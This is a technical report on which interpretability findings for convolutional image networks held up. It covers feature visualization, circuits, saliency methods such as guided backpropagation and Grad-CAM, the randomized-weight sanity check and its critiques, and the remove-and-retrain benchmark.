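# Which findings from convolutional-network interpretability survived later scrutiny

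## Convolutional networks and the early claims about what happens inside them

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each category on a fixed list ("tabby cat", "fire engine"). A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the program's rules by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of photographs. The design goes back to around 1990, but it took over image recognition only after 2012, when a convolutional network reached an error rate of 16.4 per cent in the ImageNet photograph-labelling competition, compared with 26.1 per cent for the runner-up.

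Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, described that jump and complained that nobody had a clear account of why these networks performed so well. Anyone can print out the weights, but people can't understand a network just by reading tens of millions of numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what those numbers compute.

### From pixels to class scores

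VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), is the simplest of the well-known networks to follow step by step. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer applies filters to these grids. A filter is a small block of weights, here three pixels wide, three pixels high and three colours deep, so it has 27 weights. At each patch of the image, the network multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. The sum measures how well the patch matches the filter's pattern. Repeating this at every pixel produces a grid of sums called an activation map. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, so it produces 64 of these grids, or channels.

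In *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014) describe a toy layer with one filter for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges. Each position in the horizontal channel responds to horizontal edges in its own part of the image, and the vertical channel does the same for vertical edges.

Each sum then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(0, x)$, keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. Without the ReLU, stacked layers could compute only a weighted sum of the input, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. With it, later layers can combine earlier patterns into new ones. A filter in the second layer of VGG-16 spans all 64 channels below it (3 × 3 × 64, or 576 weights), so it can match an arrangement of first-layer patterns, such as two edges that meet in a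 corner.

A max-pooling step follows every two or three of these layers. It divides each grid into two-by-two squares and keeps only the largest value in each. Five rounds of pooling shrink the grids from 224 positions across to 7, while the number of channels rises from 64 to 512. The result is 512 coarse maps, each showing how strongly some pattern occurred and roughly where.

Three fully connected layers follow, in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer below. The last has 1,000 neurons, one per class, and their outputs are the logits: raw scores, which *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes as the evidence for each class. A final step called softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

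$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

A class's probability can change while its logit stays the same. If two classes both have a logit of 2, each has a probability of 0.5. If one logit falls to 0, the other class's probability rises to 0.88, even though the evidence for that class has not changed. Many interpretability methods work with logits for this reason.

Most claims about a network's insides concern units, which are single channels of a convolutional layer or single neurons of a fully connected layer. Each position in a channel depends on only part of the image, its receptive field. Two stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters cover 5 × 5 pixels, three cover 7 × 7, and pooling widens the field much faster. This arithmetic gives an upper limit, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured how much of that area affects a unit's activation.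 For each unit, they took the images that activated it most, covered one small patch at a time at about 5,000 places per image, and recorded how the activation changed. In the last pooling layer of a scene-recognition network, the measured field was about 72 pixels across, compared with a theoretical 195.

The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel also recurs throughout this report. It is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel's value changes very slightly and everything else stays fixed. In a purely linear model, $S = w \cdot I + b$, the gradient is the pixel's weight, and it holds for changes of any size. Deep networks are not linear, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) treats the network as approximately linear near a given image. Its gradients therefore describe very small changes to that image and may not hold for larger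 ones.

Backpropagation, the procedure used in training to compute how each weight affects the error, also computes these pixel gradients in a single backward pass. It starts at the logit and applies the chain rule layer by layer back to the pixels. A ReLU passes the gradient on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the position that held the largest value.

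### The networks and datasets

Two collections of photographs and four networks come up repeatedly. The 2012 competition version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. Places, described in Zhou, Khosla and colleagues' *Places* (2016), has more than 10 million photographs sorted by scene (bedroom, canyon, waiting room) into 434 categories; an earlier release had 205.

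AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012, has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that set a new record in the 2014 ImageNet challenge. ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), stacks 50 layers in blocks of three, with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output.

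### What the first papers claimed

In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) distinguish early attempts to explain a network's outputs from attempts to interpret its internals. Both began at about the same time, but explaining outputs drew more attention while classification was the dominant task.

Saliency maps are explanations of a network's outputs, in the form of heat maps that show how much each pixel or region of an image mattered to the result. In December 2013 Simonyan and colleagues built one from the pixel gradients to rank an image's pixels by their influence on a class score. They expected the high-ranking pixels to lie on the object, so they converted the maps into boxes around objects and entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, with an error of 46.4 per cent. The winner, a fully supervised method unlike theirs, had an error of 29.9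 per cent.

A month earlier Zeiler and Fergus had made a similar claim without using gradients. They wanted to know whether the network identified the object's location or relied on the surroundings, so they slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the top answer became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball with it. The published figure has three photographs, and they concluded that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene".

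Feature visualization, the synthesis of an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible, is older than any of the four networks. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (June 2009), started from random noise, computed the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the input, moved the input a step in that direction and repeated until the activation stopped rising. In symbols, they sought

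$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x),$$

where $h$ is the unit's activation and the fixed norm $\rho$ rules out the cheap solution of ever larger pixel values. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same picture, and they claimed that interpretation was possible "at the unit level". Their networks were small and not convolutional, and their images were handwritten digits and natural patches of 12 × 12 pixels. At 20 × 20 the search no longer settled on a single answer.

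By November 2017 researchers had applied the method to GoogLeNet and were making stronger claims for it. *Feature Visualization* argued that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes", an advantage over collecting real photographs that excite a unit. The accompanying blog post, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), promised pictures of what every neuron in the network detects. The article was more cautious. It includes a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and it warns that single neurons may be the wrong thing to interpret.

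In December 2014, Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet-style network on Places and reported that "object detectors emerge from training CNNs to perform scene classification". This was surprising because the training labels gave only the type of scene. A photograph might be labeled as a bedroom, with nothing marking the bed. Crowd workers looked at the image regions that activated each unit most strongly and named what they had in common. Of the 256 units in the last pooling layer, 115 did not detect objects, and the team left open the possibility that textures or parts made up some of the representation.

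Zeiler and Fergus had already examined object parts in 2013. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the same feature in each (the left eye, for example) and compared the resulting changes in a layer's activations. If the layer responds to left eyes similarly across dogs, the changes should go in the same direction. Their score measures disagreement in sign, so lower means more consistent. In layer 5 it was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random regions. They took this as "some degree of correspondence" between parts.

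In November 2014, Simon and colleagues asked more directly whether a network trained on ImageNet already contains implicit part detectors, and concluded that it does. They used 11,788 bird photographs in which people had marked the body parts. For each part, they picked the one channel out of 256 whose gradients clustered closest to the marks. On new photographs, the chosen channels located parts with an average error of 17% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. However, the same channel was chosen for the beak, crown, forehead, both eyes, nape, throat and breast, so it tracked something more like the front end of a bird than any single part.

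Circuits came last. In March 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Zoom In* (2020), put forward three claims which they themselves called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer (often just one unit).
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand.
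3. Similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) describes a circuit in InceptionV1 that builds a car detector from earlier features, with positive weights from window detectors at the top and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The paper offers only anecdotal evidence for its claim that similar features and circuits form in different models. It modelled its three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, and it notes that Schwann's third claim was badly wrong.

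### Four questions for a surviving claim

All of this work relied on pictures, which easily persuade viewers. Erhan and colleagues admitted that they had no objective measure for comparing their three methods and judged the results by eye. Four questions provide a stricter test of a claim.

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network learned. A heat map that outlines a dog is not enough to show this, because a plain edge filter, with no training, outlines the dog too. If a map looks the same after someone replaces the trained weights with random ones, it carries no information about what training produced. Simon and colleagues ran a loosely related check. When they repeated their procedure on a network trained only on the bird photographs, the error roughly doubled, to 0.36, so their result depended partly on what the ImageNet network had learned.

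An explanation should also predict responses to images that were not used to form it. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit that seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads. This interpretation came from a synthesised image with two eyes and some downward curves, and it was wrong. Further synthesised images, some without eyes, suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon that was close enough to dog fur in colour and texture to activate the unit.

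Naming a unit correctly does not show that it matters to the output. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on a car, while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A further test is therefore whether changing the named component changes the network's behaviour as predicted. Researchers can ablate a unit, which sets its output to zero, or edit the weights. Olah and colleagues accepted a demanding version of this test, in which anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

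The last test is whether the explanation beats a simple alternative, or baseline. The dog-face scores mean little without the scores for random regions, and in layer 7 the two are nearly the same, with eyes and noses at 0.068 to 0.069 and random regions at 0.073. For a saliency map, a fair baseline might be a blob in the middle of the frame, where photographers tend to put their subject. For a unit, it might be a random direction in the same layer, since a person who looks long enough at the top images for almost any direction will often find a theme.

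## Saliency maps and the test with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made comparing trained and random weights a routine test and applied it to the popular saliency methods, and some of the best-looking maps failed. Researchers have since argued about whether the methods or the test is to blame, and their arguments depend on how each method computes its map.

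### How the methods compute a map

Each method starts from an image $x$ and the logit $S$ of one class. The plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues used in 2013, is

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

A saliency map gives a number for every pixel (strictly, for each of its three colours). The maps are very noisy, and several later methods are attempts to clean them up.

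Gradient times input multiplies each of these numbers by the pixel's own value, $x \odot \partial S/\partial x$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The gradient measures how fast the logit would change as the pixel changes, while the product estimates how much of the logit the pixel supplies. In a ReLU network without biases, the constants added to each unit's sum, these estimates add up exactly to the logit. Scaling the image scales the logit by the same factor, $S(\lambda x) = \lambda S(x)$, and differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives $x \cdot \partial S/\partial x = S$. Most real networks have biases, but Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, found that in VGG-19 the pixel scores still sum to something roughly proportional to the logit.

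A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, if its effect has levelled off by the time it reaches its actual value. Integrated Gradients gets around this by fading in the photograph from a reference image $b$, usually all zeros. It averages the gradient over the intermediate images and multiplies by the distance each pixel travelled:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \partial_j S\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt,$$

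where $\partial_j S$ is the gradient with respect to pixel $j$, and $t$ runs from 0 (the reference image) to 1 (the photograph).

SmoothGrad tackles the noise directly. It makes $N$ copies of the image, adds different random noise $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_N$ to each, and averages the maps:

$$M_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{M(x + \varepsilon_1) + \dots + M(x + \varepsilon_N)}{N}.$$

Here $M$ can be any of the other methods.

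Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU wherever the ReLU's input was positive. A "deconvolutional" method from Zeiler and Fergus lets it through wherever the backward signal is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[f^{l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\;R^{l+1},$$

where $f^l$ is the unit's activation and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above. Its maps are crisp, with much of the background gone.

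Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer and never goes down to the pixels. For each channel $k$, with activation map $A^k$, it averages the gradient of the logit over all $Z$ positions. It uses that average as the channel's weight, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

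The result is a coarse grid, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged grid by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

### A two-pixel example

Take a network with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2), \quad S_A = h_1 - h_2, \quad S_B = h_1 - 3h_2.$$

At $x = (1, 1)$ the hidden units are 2 and 1, so the logits are 1 for class A and −1 for class B. Raising $x_2$ slightly raises both hidden units equally. The two effects cancel in the logit for A, while the logit for B falls twice as fast as $x_2$ rises. The gradients are therefore $(1, 0)$ for A and $(1, -2)$ for B. Gradient times input gives the same values because both pixels equal 1, and each class's values sum to its logit. Integrated Gradients from a reference of $(0, 0)$ also gives these values because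 the gradient is constant along the path.

For class A, guided backpropagation starts with a signal of +1 at $h_1$ and −1 at $h_2$. It discards the −1, passes the +1 down to both pixels and returns $(1, 1)$. For class B, it discards a −3 and again returns $(1, 1)$. The map shows $x_2$ as evidence for both classes, although $x_2$ has no net effect on A and counts against B. The two classes differ only in the weights −1 and −3, and any other negative weights would give the same map.

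### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the layer that outputs the logits down to the layer nearest the pixels, and recomputed the maps after each step. They compared each new map with the original using several measures. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels' scores. They computed it both with the signs of the scores and on absolute values. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small patches by their means, variances and covariance. Another measure is the correlation between the directions of edges in the two maps. A gradient map compared with random noise scored close to zero on all of these measures.

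The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights were randomized, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM showed "no change regardless of model degradation". The evidence that Grad-CAM passed is mixed, though. Its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, alongside those of the two methods that failed, so the conclusion that it passed rests on the other measures and on how the maps looked.

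Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks had been randomized, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high. The signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still highlighted the same pixels, but the signs showing whether each pixel counted for or against the class had become arbitrary. The maps kept their resemblance to the bird because these methods multiply by the input, and a photograph multiplied by either of two different random grids still looks like the photograph. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on a background of zeros, the product is zero outside the digit whatever the gradient is.

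The team also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the rest intact, and got similar results. For a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map looked almost identical with trained weights and with random ones.

The claim that guided backpropagation maps showed "no change" was too strong. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps identical when early layers were randomized. In their own runs, the maps still didn't change when the last layer was randomized, so the method still fails the test at the top of the network.

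Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels from MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network trained on the true labels, and their Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and the digit remained clearly visible in Integrated Gradients maps. An analyst could easily have mistaken either for a sensible explanation. They did not run this test on ImageNet, so its evidence comes from small, simple pictures.

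For comparison, the team ran an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The team also showed how convolution alone can produce this resemblance. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine overlapping filter positions around it are active. That pattern is constant inside a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even when the filter has learned nothing.

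### Why guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, had already worked out what guided backpropagation does in a random network. They took one convolutional layer with many random filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer with random weights $V_i$. For an image patch $y$, the backward pass adds up the filters that were active on it:

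$$\sum_i h(V_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0].$$

For the plain gradient, $h(V_i)$ is $V_i$. Positive and negative weights are equally common, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation uses $\max(0, V_i)$, so all the remaining filters have positive weights. Each active filter matches the patch to some degree, and the rest of its content is random and averages out. The sum therefore points towards the patch, and all the patches together reconstruct the photograph, regardless of the class.

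The recovery works because convolutional filters are small. With filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough for a close copy. In the experiments, 64 convolutional filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer of 70,000 neurons.

The recovery is only partial in a trained network, because learned filters don't respond to every patch. The first layer tends to drop patches without edges, for instance, and later layers remove more, which produces the clean background. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 layer by layer to see which layers mattered. Trained weights in the convolutional layers removed background, but in the fully connected layers on top they made almost no difference compared with random ones. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The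 plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided one hardly changed.

Other methods fail for a different reason. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. In one common variant only positive contributions count:

$$r_j^{l} = \sum_i \frac{[w_{ij} h_j]^+}{\sum_k [w_{ik} h_k]^+}\; r_i^{l+1},$$

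where $[\cdot]^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer then amounts to multiplying by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of such matrices, under mild conditions, approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same output.

An example with two units per layer shows how maps for different classes become nearly identical. Suppose each unit passes two-thirds of its share to the unit directly below and one-third to the other. Class A starts as $(1, 0)$ and class B as $(0, 1)$. One layer down, they are $(0.67, 0.33)$ and $(0.33, 0.67)$. After five layers, they are $(0.502, 0.498)$ and $(0.498, 0.502)$, too close for a viewer to tell the maps apart.

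Sixt and colleagues then checked real networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 200 images. Without changing any weights, they compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares activations with those for a reference image, did not have this problem because its rule lets negative and positive contributions mix.

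The rank-one proof doesn't extend to guided backpropagation, whose extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. For that case, Sixt and colleagues cite Nie. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain both cases in the same way. In its account, the backward signal aligns with the input over successive layers, and the map changes only when new weights break that alignment.

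### The case against the test

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected early that their method appeared to fail the test with random weights because taking absolute values removed the signs. The method passes when the signs are kept, which is consistent with what Adebayo and colleagues measured. The disagreement is largely about whether people who use the maps will look at the signs.

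Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a more basic objection to the test images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and the map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps can therefore agree even when the saliency method is sound. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one centred object, may have the same problem. The choice of task is a confounder because it affects both the trained network and the images used to test it.

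They built tasks where the right answer is known and a network with random weights cannot find it. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to the digits, then trained one network to name the shape and a second to name the digit. They also placed pairs of small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. In the published examples, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso when the network had been trained on the task, but marked both pictures when the weights were random.

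The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. It is also compatible with Nie's account, because a network that learns to disregard baboons may do so in its convolutional filters, which shape the map. Yona and Greenfeld compared separately trained networks with a random one. They didn't test whether the map changes when it is computed for a different class in the same trained network, and guided backpropagation fails that test.

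Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three object-detection networks on 15 images and concluded that the test's outcome depends more on the network than on the saliency method. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on their sensitivity scale with EfficientDet-D0 and 1 with Faster R-CNN. But EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, so the guided rule never applies and the 7 is in effect the plain gradient's score.

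Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) made the most detailed case against the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had invented LRP, so they had a stake in the result. They started from a discrepancy between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient-based methods under randomization, but better when the researchers covered the regions each map ranked highest and measured how the network's output changed.

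Part of their answer is noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two unrelated noise patterns have zero covariance, so their similarity is close to zero, and low similarity counts as success. A program that printed fresh random dots for every image would do superbly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave a good deal like noise, which flatters them.

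Randomizing from the top also leaves much of the network as it was. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layers can, so a correct map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a neuron with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times any in the other. By Binder's formula, the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one at most about 3 per cent of the time. In a ResNet, the shortcuts also carry activations past the randomized layer. When the team randomized a late layer of ResNet-34, the logits still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either.

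Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights. They conclude that the test can show whether it does, but that researchers shouldn't rank methods by how much the map changes. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the evidence against guided backpropagation. Noise can make a method look more sensitive than it is, but it can't make two maps look the same. The point about surviving layers doesn't affect the comparison between classes either, because that comparison involves no randomization.

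### Repairs, and what a result licenses

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Weber and one other member of the team had also worked on Binder's paper. Their Smooth version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of each image before comparing them, and randomizes layers from the bottom up so that no trained layers remain below the randomized ones. With less noise, the gradient-based methods did worse, as Binder's argument predicts. But the largest SSIM gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that this averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the difference.

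Their Efficient version drops similarity altogether. It sorts a map's values into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ (higher when the values are spread more evenly over the bins), and reports the relative rise after full randomization:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map from the random network. On this measure guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 ranking. It's hard to know how much weight to give that. The team included a map of pure random numbers as a floor, and in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of LRP landed below it. All ten real methods changed to some extent under randomization, so on the most lenient reading every one of them passes, guided backpropagation included.

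The test has nevertheless become standard. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the measures of fidelity to the model, and papers that propose new methods in 2026 still run it, usually with some adjustment. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism and reports rank correlation and edge directions at full randomization. This only partly solves the problem, since uncorrelated noise also scores well on rank correlation. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies Integrated Gradients to a weather-forecasting model, makes a more useful change. It compares the trained and the random model's maps with the input as well as with each other, which can reveal a map that merely copies the input.

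Whether a saliency map passes the randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the top tenth of patches in an image classifier's built-in map before and after randomization overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The same two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure when taken alone. Smooth maps with no negative values score high on cosine similarity almost regardless of where their peaks are.

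If a map fails the test on more than one measure, we can therefore conclude only that it carries little or no information about the randomized layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gives a clear example. After random weights replaced the last three layers of VGG-16, the maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Activations in the earlier, unchanged layers can explain some resemblance, but hardly that much. Such a map is unsuitable for explaining why a network answered "tabby" and not "tiger cat", because the last layers make that choice. It might still locate the animal in a photograph with nothing else in it, as an edge detector might.

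Passing the test shows even less, only that a map is not merely a filtered copy of the image. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test for this purpose because its masks look like the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet images, the regions selected for trained and fully random networks had an intersection over union of only 0.042. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, and Gupta and Arora's method illustrates why. They compute gradient times input for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class gives it the most extreme score. With random gradients and 1,000 classes, each pixel has about a one in a thousand chance of being kept, so the map goes almost blank and passes. It would pass even if a trained network's output did not depend on the pixels the method keeps. Checking whether it does requires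 altering the image, for example by removing those pixels.

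## Whether saliency maps show what a network relies on

The usual removal test is to grey out the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest, run the network again and measure how far its accuracy falls. But a photograph full of grey specks is unlike anything in the training set, so accuracy may fall just because the images are unfamiliar.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a fixed average value. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information a network needs to name the object, so the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the altered photographs were unlike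 those it was trained on.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues built retraining into the test and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In every image, replace the highest-ranked pixels (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of them) with the average value.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
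4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Lower accuracy is better here because it means the map picked out pixels the new network needed. The team compared the maps with two baselines that don't depend on any network: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. They ran the test on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds).

They also included two variants of SmoothGrad. Squared SmoothGrad squares the map of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps. If a pixel's gradient in four noisy copies is +3, −3, +3 and −3, SmoothGrad scores the pixel 0, while both variants score it 9.

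The table shows accuracy, in per cent, after the team removed the top 90 per cent of pixels. The last three rows all start from the plain gradient.

| Ranking | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel filter | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.69 | 59.76 |
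| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The ImageNet results were similar. Accuracy was 63.53 per cent for the random ranking, 66.75 for the gradient, 68.20 for Integrated Gradients and 70.38 for guided backpropagation, but only 11.09 for squared SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level of removal. Their full results support this from 30 per cent removal upwards, but guided backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10 per cent.

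Some of this poor performance probably comes from how the team ranked the pixels. They kept the signs of the scores, so pixels with strongly negative scores ranked last and remained even when 90 per cent of the image was removed. Those pixels can still matter to the network, because a negative score means that a pixel counts against the class. In another experiment, the team kept only a tenth of the pixels and retrained. On Food 101, accuracy was 82.35 per cent with the top tenth by Integrated Gradients, 80.87 with the bottom tenth and about 68 with a random tenth, so both ends of the ranking were far more informative than a random sample. When the team squared the scores, which moves both ends to the top, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. The signed rankings did do worse than random, but this doesn't show that the methods can't find relevant pixels.

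Retraining also has a cost. The accuracy belongs to the new network, and the map was meant to explain the old one. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, objected that a retrained network may turn to parts of the image that the original ignored. A small example that Hooker and colleagues used to defend ROAR shows how far apart the two networks can be. Each data point has 16 numbers:

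$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0).$$

The signal $z$ determines the label $y$ and enters only the first four of the sixteen numbers, because $a$ is zero elsewhere. A random disturbance $\eta$ enters all sixteen, and $\varepsilon$ adds a little more noise. The team tested the worst possible ranking, with the twelve signal-free numbers at the top. A linear model lost accuracy quickly as they deleted those twelve without retraining it, but when they retrained it, it lost no accuracy until all twelve were gone. They concluded that deletion without retraining gives a wrong ranking a good score.

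But the original linear model does generally use those twelve numbers. They carry the disturbance, and subtracting them helps to cancel it in the first four. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can combine the first four in a way that cancels the disturbance. ROAR measures how well a new network can recover the label from what is left of the image. This is useful information about the data, but it may not show what the original network relied on.

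### The shape of the deleted region

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) found a further problem, which affects saliency methods that do well on the test as well as those that do badly: the shape of the deleted area changes the score. They compared two ways of deleting random pixels from CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, without using a network to choose them. One scatters the deleted pixels over the image, and the other deletes a single rectangle of the same total area. With half of the image deleted, a retrained network scored 70.99 per cent after scattered deletion and 28.15 per cent after the rectangle. With 90 per cent deleted, the scores were 61.95 and 5.33 per cent.

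This is because neighbouring pixels look alike. When deleted pixels are scattered, a network can fill in the gaps from those that remain, but deleting a rectangle can remove the bird's whole head. A map that groups its high scores into solid patches will therefore do well under ROAR even if their locations are arbitrary.

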